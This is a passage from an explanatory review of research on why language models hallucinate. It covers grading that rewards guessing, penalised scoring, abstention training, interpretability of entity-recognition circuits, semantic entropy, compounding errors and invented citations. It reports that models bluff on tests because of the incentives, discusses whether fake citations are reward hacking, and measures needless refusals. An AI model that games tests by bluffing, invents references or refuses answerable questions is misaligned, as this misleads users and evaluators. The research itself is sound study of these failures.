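The theorem permits this because such a program has a large δ. Suppose a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know", but only 5% of the replies in its training text do so. That reply is the only text above the cutoff, so δ is the difference between 100% and 5%, or 0.95, which is enough to push the bound below zero. Error is therefore unavoidable only for models that match their training text, as base models do. Adding some "I don't know" replies to the training text would not prevent errors, because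 a base model would give that reply only as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time.

In the theorem, "calibration" means that the model's output matches the training text in one respect, whereas in everyday use it means that a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can be calibrated in the everyday sense but badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The 2026 version accepts this and says that well-behaved assistants should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

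Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli reached the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Yona, Geva and Matias, in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), summarise this result as a proof that no computable model can learn every possible set of true answers. The proof uses diagonalisation. It starts from a list of all computable models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on, so that every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

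The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as an error. Xu and his co-authors count any response other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and his co-authors treat abstention as valid, which is why their database never fails. The diagonal proof also gives no error rate, since a model that was wrong about only one question would satisfy its conclusion.

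Two further results concern the trade-off between producing only valid statements and producing the full range of them. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a learner that sees valid sentences from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. They found a method that eventually produces only valid sentences, but it may cover just a small part of the language. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved in 2025 that, for many collections of languages, any learner that goes beyond its examples will either produce some invalid sentences or miss some valid ones. This fits the example of the database, which avoids falsehoods by leaving most questions unanswered. None of these proofs shows how much a real assistant would have to leave unanswered to be reliable.

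### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could prevent errors by teaching models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way people grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can expect 1/365 of a point from guessing and nothing from abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. The same incentive applies to models that search the web when the search finds nothing.

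Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes more false statements. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained from the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones reverses the ranking, giving −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini.

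Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

| How the test grades answers | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice and comparison | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
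| Program that checks each instruction | IFEval | None |
| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Language model that gives marks out of 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench, which uses real conversations, may favour guessing. Its instructions assign a score of 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors. Several of the other tests use a language model to compare answers, and these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which also rewards bluffing.

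The survey is good evidence about what popular tests reward, but weaker evidence about why models guess, because it doesn't measure how much developers rely on these scores when choosing training methods. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues say more cautiously that hallucinations persist "partly" because of the incentives, and that evaluations do not cause them directly. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, do penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few of these can outweigh the many that reward guessing, and would prefer to change the popular tests.

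### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

The change they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns q − L(1 − q) points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is worthwhile only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make t the threshold, set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The September 2025 paper prints 2 for 75%, which is a mistake, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds. The 2026 version uses 3.)

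Indian entrance exams such as the JEE penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and the engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. The penalty should be stated because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up weight limit for a lift is more dangerous than a made-up expansion of an acronym. When the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do well whether the penalty is low or high. Otherwise, a model that guesses freely will do best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains will do best when it is high.

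GPT-5-mini adapted when Kalai and colleagues told it and o4-mini that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It attempted an additional 62% or so of the questions and got only about one in eleven of those right, so it had mostly been right to abstain from them.

The larger experiment tested a simple way of reducing errors in four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The figures below give the results without and with this check.

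| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with a hidden penalty of 1 | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it after looking at either penalised score. Because the hidden penalty is enough to reverse the decision, the experiment supports penalties in general more strongly than it supports stating them. Stating the penalty did change the models' behaviour, since even without the check every model scored higher when the penalty was stated than when it was hidden. The check also helped slightly when the question stated that there was no penalty, but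 then the model used it differently, to choose the better of its two answers.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by abstaining from every question, and the instructions gave them the information they needed to do so. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that a stated penalty is artificial, because users rarely tell an assistant how confident it should be.

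### Training models to abstain

Developers can use the same scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning. TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which fixes the confidence threshold at 50%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Explicit Risk Thresholding was meant to train one model for every threshold by putting a randomly chosen target in each prompt and setting the penalty to match, but the model's rate of wrong answers barely changed with the target.

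*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method draws several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each wrong answer loses 1 point at a confidence target of 50% and 9 points at a target of 90%. After the division, however, an abstention counts as +1.73 and a wrong answer as −0.58 at both targets. The model receives the same signal for both, so that signal can't teach it to treat them differently. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups had one or two.

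They fixed this by leaving out the division. In the same group, the signal then becomes nine times as strong at the higher target. But questions with high targets dominated training and made it unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for those questions. Multiplying all the rewards at a given target by the same positive number does not change when answering is the better choice.

The method worked on a model with 4 billion parameters. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Raising the target hardly affected models trained with earlier methods. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the model was about as accurate as one with ordinary training, so it had lost little knowledge by learning to abstain.

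The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. The model was trained on mathematics problems and questions from a set called HotpotQA, and it usually met its targets on tests of those kinds. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks about obscure facts, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 after ordinary training. It abstained more often there and so gave fewer wrong answers, but most of the answers it did give were wrong. A version with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37 points. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, which leaves the model with less information for deciding whether to answer. The singleton result applies to these questions, so the method helped least where the theory predicts the most hallucination.

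### What better incentives cannot fix

Yona and colleagues, at Google Research and Tel Aviv University, give a reason to expect such results. A model's confidence can match its overall accuracy without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, but its confidence doesn't show which questions it should skip. To abstain well, it must assign higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

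They measure how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the studies they reviewed, which used various signals of confidence, scores on factual questions were usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and scored 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only with a score of 0.95 or more.

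This is a simulation, and the losses would differ for a model with another error rate, but it shows the trade-off developers face. Making an assistant abstain more often also makes it withhold many correct answers, which users may dislike more than the occasional falsehood. Right-or-wrong tests are therefore only part of the reason models guess. Yona and colleagues suggest that models should still give uncertain answers, but express their uncertainty in wording that reflects how likely they are to give the same answer again. That would keep the correct answers, but it only helps with errors the model is unsure about.

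*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects to treating hallucination mainly as a problem of confidence, because abstaining and hedging don't help when a model is confident and wrong. A model with a false picture of the world will pass its own confidence threshold and answer. Penalties could make it less confident in general, but they can't supply the missing fact.

Another objection is that the singleton theorem depends on the share of facts missing from the training text and on δ, both of which researchers can estimate only indirectly. *Innovation* (2026) tries to improve on this by looking for the weakest condition that still implies hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework. It identifies a property called innovation, broadly a model's tendency to produce statements beyond those in its training data. Researchers can measure the rate of innovation directly.

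*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues against expecting more capable models to become better calibrated without changes to the tests, on the grounds that calibration does not improve steadily with capability and that successive stages of post-training make it worse. The GPT-4 measurements fit the second point, but they come from one model on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention can instead improve calibration, as it did on He and colleagues' mathematics problems.

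The theory's most important gap is that it does not separate the effects of ignorance and incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and his co-authors name both as causes but never test how much each contributes. A model may invent a reference because it cannot recall the real one, or because training rewarded plausible references more than admissions of ignorance. To tell these causes apart, an experiment has to keep the model's knowledge roughly constant while changing what an honest answer would be. It could, for instance, compare requests for obscure works that exist with requests that no real work could satisfy.

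## How a model recalls a fact, invents one and builds on the error

Researchers can also study why a model guesses by recording the numbers it computes between a question and its answer, changing some of them, and seeing whether the answer changes. Much of this work compares familiar names with unfamiliar ones. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

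### From a name to an answer

A model turns each token of a question into a long list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, each list has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 successive layers, each of which adds to it. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron transforms each list separately. The final list for the last token determines the probability of each possible next token.

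Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how a fact moves through this network. Attention heads in early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, so the list for "Jordan" comes to represent Michael Jordan rather than anyone called Jordan. Heads in later layers pick out the attribute the question asks for and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. When the name is unfamiliar, these heads find little to pick out, but the word "sport" still makes the names of sports likely. When the researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "pickleball".

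In a chat, Claude declined to guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes this to a circuit that is active by default and pushes the model towards replying that it has too little information. Claude recognises Jordan's name, which suppresses the circuit, but it does not recognise Batkin's. The researchers tested this by changing the activity of features, which are patterns in the lists of numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. When they switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, Claude said quite consistently that he plays chess. When they suppressed those features while asking about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

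Switching on the "unknown name" features, however, did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Interventions also usually had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even for short prompts.

The circuit can also fail without intervention, because Claude can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The same mechanism might explain DeepSeek's guesses at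 Kalai's birthday, since his name appears on many papers but his birthday appears on few web pages. However, the study did not cover DeepSeek's models.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features in models whose parameters are public. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of numbers x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

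x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a measures how active that direction is. For any one token, almost all the a's are zero. Researchers can "steer" the model by adding a multiple of one direction to x and letting the computation continue.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that track familiarity by testing Gemma on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown entities, and chose the directions that separated the two groups best across all four types of entity. The best ones were in the middle layers. One of these was active on unfamiliar or altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

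Ferrando and colleagues then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost all of them. It also made later attention heads attend less to the name, so it probably interferes with recall as well. When they altered the model so that no layer could write to that direction, it declined far fewer questions. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one example it led the model to invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

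These directions came from the base model, yet they changed the assistant's behaviour. Apparently, pretraining had produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training then connected it to declining to answer. This adds to the statistical theory of why base models guess, because a base model may make up an answer about an unfamiliar name even though its internal activity already distinguishes that name from familiar ones.

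### Why the signal does not always stop the answer

Two papers from 2026 examined how a model can contain such a signal and still answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about invented places such as Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers could perfectly separate invented entities from real ones. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

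Detecting the problem was much easier than correcting it. When Galeone and colleagues steered the model along the average difference between invented and real entities, it fabricated more. A direction based on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" worked better, reducing fabrication to about 40% without making the model decline any of 50 questions about real entities. But this direction was almost perpendicular to the one that promotes refusals. Rotating it 15 degrees towards refusal raised the share of questions declined from 13% to 60% in a harder set, which included one about who signed the fictional Treaty of Valmora.

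Galeone and colleagues also amplified a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals, which seems to conflict with the almost complete refusal that Ferrando and colleagues produced. The results may differ because the teams intervened at different layers. Ferrando and colleagues found heads that extract facts in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They steered the model in its middle layers, before those heads, whereas Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22, after them. If this explains the difference, a signal of unfamiliarity has to arrive early enough to affect recall.

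Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, also found that timing matters. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, questions that had no definite answer or came with too little information. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an admission such as "Unsure". The higher-scoring token matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The gap between the scores usually reflected whether the question was answerable, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

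Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to a small group of components, typically about 5% of a model's attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers. Even when a model abstained, the balance shifted towards abstaining only in about the last fifth of its layers. Amplifying the components that promoted abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised needless refusals from 32% to about 42%. A small classifier based on the components' activity did better, increasing correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cutting needless refusals to 13%.

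These findings seem to differ from those for Claude, which declines to answer by default. The two may be compatible, since a default tendency to decline can still take effect late. They may also differ because the models do, or because models handle unfamiliar names and missing information differently. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and none of these papers examined the largest models of its time. The evidence supports the claim that models contain usable information about gaps in their knowledge, but it does not yet support a single account of how that information affects their answers.

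### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Most users cannot inspect a model's internal numbers, but they can ask it the same question again. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. Models also vary their wording, so a program that compares the answers has to separate differences in meaning from differences in phrasing.

The method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* does this in three steps.

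1. The program draws about ten answers to the same question.
2. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scales the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a group.

If the model's probabilities are not available, the program can use each group's share of the answers, which works about as well. Suppose the model answers a question about a drug ten times, naming one protein variant in six answers and another in four. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. The table compares this case with three other hypothetical ones.

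| Ten answers to the same question | Size of groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris", correctly, in ten different wordings | 10 | 0 |
| Two protein variants | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| Ten different birthdays | 1 each | 2.30 |
| The same wrong birthday every time | 10 | 0 |

A program that treated each wording as a separate answer would also give "Paris" a score of 2.30, so a well-known fact would look like a wild guess. Grouping answers by meaning solves that problem, but the score still measures only disagreement. It therefore misses errors that a model repeats every time, as in the last row, a limitation that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

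Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time. For entropy calculated without grouping, the figure was 69%. The semantic entropy figure stayed between 78% and 81% across model families and across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so larger models were no harder to check this way. The tests counted all wrong answers, including those a model gave consistently, so the result suggests that arbitrary guesses made up a large share of the errors.

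Grouping can also go wrong. When a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" to a question about the launch of a television service, the program treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply. Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared several new answers to each question.

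Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, use a version of this idea that needs less computation. Their program picks out names, numbers and other key details in a text, turns each one into a question, and checks whether the model gives the same detail again. In their example, a text says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, but when questioned, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. The program also flags a repeated detail if the model gave several alternatives similar probabilities. On three sets of questions, the method ranked first or second in every comparison. On a set of biographies, it did worse than SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares a text with other versions that the model writes. A different model can answer the follow-up questions, which should help when the two models do not share a misconception.

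Consistency is an even weaker sign of whether a question can be answered. When Nguyen and colleagues used semantic entropy to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, it did little better than chance on average. This is unsurprising, because semantic entropy is zero whether a model declines every time or invents the same answer every time.

### When one false claim follows another

In a long answer, the model predicts each new claim from text that includes its earlier ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) builds on two earlier findings about how this can go wrong. Muru Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model may make a false statement and then defend it, even though it can identify the statement as false when asked about it separately. Adi Simhi and colleagues found in 2025 that models sometimes give false answers with high certainty to questions they can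 answer correctly.

Chakrabarti tested eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies for a test called FActScore, answered open-ended questions from LongFact++, and described subjects from WildHallucinations that had come up in real conversations with chatbots. Claude split the responses into claims and checked most of them by searching the web, and those from WildHallucinations against a fixed collection of web pages. Below, a "false" claim is one for which Claude did not find support, and "scale" means the number of parameters.

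To see whether errors cluster, Chakrabarti compared the claims that followed a true claim with those that followed a false one. The figures below come from LongFact++ responses that contained both kinds.

| Model | Next claim false after a true claim | Next claim false after a false claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
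| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk is the second percentage divided by the first. It rises with model size, but the difference between the two percentages stays at about 20 points from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The relative risk grows mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim, though they also make fewer after a false one.

Some of the clustering may also come from the subject matter. A passage about someone's obscure early career is likely to contain several errors, whether or not one causes the next. Using only responses with both true and false claims reduces this problem by excluding subjects about which the model got everything right or everything wrong, but some parts of a subject are still harder than others.

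### Bias, risk and an attempt to reduce them

Chakrabarti proposes an explanation that compares each model with a stronger one. For each token that might come next, δ is the logarithm of the probability that the weaker model gives it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the stronger model gives it. The average of δ², weighted by the weaker model's probabilities, splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

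Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk. Suppose the weaker model gives "C" and "D" a probability of 0.5 each, while the stronger one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for "C" and 1.61 for "D". The average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, and the risk is 1.21. If the stronger model had also given each token 0.5, both parts would be zero, even though the weaker model's probabilities would be the same.

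This is why Chakrabarti describes the risk as invisible to the model. That is true by definition, because risk is a difference between two models and cannot be calculated from only one of them. The definition does not establish whether risk matters in practice. Once a false claim began, the weaker model's entropy fell halfway back to normal within one token, while the risk took three to five. Risk made up 31% of the total for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 49% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Both risk and bias were smaller in the larger model, and risk's share rose only because bias shrank faster.

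To test whether risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside each of six weaker ones. Whenever the weaker model gave an unusually low probability to the token the stronger one ranked most likely, a program adjusted the weaker model's probabilities at that point or just after it. The adjustment reduced the variance of δ without changing its average. The weaker model then continued generating text.

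| Model | Later claims false without the adjustment | With the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 61% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 12% |

These are reductions of 35% to 74%. The responses stayed about the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models did not improve by saying less. Settings meant to increase the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. This is the paper's best evidence that errors can come from what happens while a model writes, as well as from what it failed to learn.

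The size of the effect is less certain. Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and had only about 20 responses for each of the Qwen3 and OLMo models. The method also needs a stronger model to decide when to intervene, and anyone who had one could let it write the answer instead. Chakrabarti therefore presents the reductions as an upper limit for this kind of control.

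A second version of the experiment changed only the words between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This result is harder to interpret because Chakrabarti picked responses in which the second claim was false, so almost any change could only improve them. Qwen3-8B normally followed a false claim with a true one about half the time, as the earlier table shows, and the intervention prevented just 33% to 39% of its second errors. Generating the second claim again without changing the words before it might have worked as well.

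Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy on false claims from four Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a response. A program that flags claims above a fixed entropy would therefore miss more of the follow-on errors, which were almost four times as numerous as the first errors. But the comparison leaves out true claims. If their entropy also falls later in a response, semantic entropy may separate true claims from false ones as well there as it does earlier.

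Chakrabarti's version of the measure may also have lowered the scores. For each claim, the program checked whether 25 other responses to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither. If a model invents a detail that no other response mentions, all 25 are classed as neither, so the entropy is zero. Follow-on errors may often be such details, because they build on an invention that appears in only one response. Asking a specific question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies, would largely avoid this problem.

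### Does reliability fall as models grow?

The title *Reliability Scales Inversely* refers to how much accuracy declines within a response. Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the share of false claims from the start of a response to its end. The table gives the starting rates for the Qwen3 models, and end rates calculated from the reported relative increases.

| Model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
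|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% → 99% | 63% → 72% | 89% → 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% → 95% | 38% → 57% | 66% → 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% → 92% | 27% → 49% | 59% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% → 69% | 21% → 42% | 50% → 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% → 36% | 19% → 34% | 54% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% → 45% | 11% → 28% | 45% → 85% |

For a typical response on FActScore, the largest model's fitted error rate rises by 230% from start to end, while the smallest model's rises by less than 2%. Even at the end, the largest model's rate is lower, with about 45% of its claims false, because the smallest model's is above 95% throughout. Over whole responses, an average of 35% of the largest model's claims were false, compared with 91% of the smallest model's.

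The relative measure exaggerates the contrast because a model that starts near 100% has little room to get worse. Chakrabarti's largest headline figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, compares the 230% increase with one of 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. That model started at 90%, so its error rate could not have risen by more than about 11%. Chakrabarti also fitted straight lines to the FActScore results, and these show losses of 24 percentage points at 4 billion parameters, 18 at 8 billion, 15 at 14 billion and 22 at 32 billion, with no steady growth over that range. If reliability means the share of claims that are true, it generally improved with size, and the paper's title is wrong.

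Some of the results still support Chakrabarti's concern. On FActScore, Qwen3-32B was slightly less accurate overall than Qwen3-14B, despite having more than twice as many parameters. It has almost 19 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, and on WildHallucinations it started well ahead, with 45% of claims false compared with 66%, but by the end of a response the rates were 85% and 88%.

Errors building on each other may not explain the whole decline. People usually begin a biography with the best-known facts, and a model trained on their writing probably does the same, so later claims may be harder to get right. Chakrabarti's analysis allows for differences between subjects but not for the order of facts within a response. Under either explanation, an accurate opening is weak evidence that the rest is accurate.

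## How invented citations arise, and how they depend on size and topic

To write a reference from memory, a model has to recall a work's title, authors, year and venue, and often an identifier such as a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article. Each field has many plausible values, and one wrong field makes the whole reference wrong. Suppose a paper could have appeared in any of 30 years and any of 1,000 journals, and each of its four authors could be any of 100,000 researchers. Identifying the year then takes about 5 bits of information, the journal about 10 and the authors about 66, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Knowing the paper's subject narrows the choices but rarely leaves only one.

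The format of a reference is much easier to learn than the details of individual works, because training text contains huge numbers of references that follow the same few patterns. A model can therefore produce a well-formed reference even when it doesn't remember a work that fits.

### Accuracy field by field

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models with 8 to 32 billion parameters for references on 50 computer science topics, without search. They checked 108,000 of the references field by field. The table shows how often two models from the same family were right when asked for 15 references at once.

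| Field | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7.1% | 13.1% |
| Venue | 23.0% | 38.6% |
| Title | 29.1% | 40.2% |
| Year | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| DOI | 20.0% | 53.5% |
| Whole reference | 2.9% | 8.0% |

Authors were the least accurate field in all nine models, as expected given how many names are possible. The larger model's accuracy on DOIs is puzzling, since a DOI is long and arbitrary. Chen and colleagues think the model had memorised unusually many of them. But their program looked works up by DOI first, so a real DOI attached to the wrong title may have counted as correct. Citation style made almost no difference, with each field's error rate varying by less than 4 percentage points across eight styles.

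Models can also keep to the requested format when they have no more real works to cite. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for five references on each of 144 questions. Their program matched 38% of Claude Sonnet's references and 24% of GPT-4o's to real works. When the prompt also required recent publication dates, usually within about the past five years, those shares fell to 12% and 2%. Both models still gave five references each time, and at most 1.5% of these had a date outside the required range. The program left about half of all references unresolved, and a manual check of 35 of the unresolved references found only four real works.

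### Which fields fail together

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 invented references that the company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged 66 to be entirely made up. Another 27 mixed real and false details, four attached a real identifier to the wrong work, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one stood out mainly for its plausible but non-existent title.

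| Subject of the reference | Title | Authors | Venue and year | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatars in virtual environments | Invented | "John Smith and Jane Doe" | Real journal, but no such article | Invented |
| Power system stability | Wrong | Right, for a real paper of 2020 | Right year, wrong publisher, volume and pages | – |
| MuSR, a test of reasoning | Right | Two missing, one added | Wrong conference and year | – |
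| Learning from few examples | Wrong | Wrong | – | Real, but belongs to another paper |

The third reference is a corrupted citation, because a reader could still find the work from its title. The second is harder to classify, because its listed authors did write a paper together that year, but nothing else in the reference would help a reader find that paper.

Ansari's method gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, so the reported finding that all 100 failed in more than one way was guaranteed. The most common secondary category, with 63 references, was a plausible title that matches no real work, which is nearly part of the definition of total invention. More usefully, 33 references had a real identifier belonging to another work, as either their primary or their secondary fault. Anyone who clicks on such a link reaches a real paper and may not notice that it is the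 wrong one. Only one person did the coding, and the proportions may differ from those in a model's ordinary output because all 100 references had already got past their authors and several reviewers.

One of the 66 completely invented citations may have come from an earlier preprint. Ansari found the same non-existent work, on depth estimation, cited in the preprint's first version, though its authors later corrected the citation. A model could have learned the false reference from that text just as it learns true ones, or the NeurIPS authors could have copied it themselves.

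Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often errors in different fields occurred together in the records that three models produced with web search. The title was also wrong in 71% of records with wrong authors, but the authors were wrong in only 33% of records with a wrong title. Wrong authors often mean that the model has described another work, whereas many title errors are small mistakes in wording. Among records with any error, 65% had only one or two wrong fields, and just 1% had three or more fields from a different paper. Completely invented records were much rarer here than among the NeurIPS references, as expected, because the prompts supplied the title and first author of a real paper.

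When models work from memory, correct fields also tend to occur in the same references. Chen and colleagues found that 8% of Qwen2.5-32B's references were right in all five fields. If the fields were right independently of one another, the figure would be about 0.4%. The model seems to have learned some references almost whole and to fill in the others with likely names, venues and dates.

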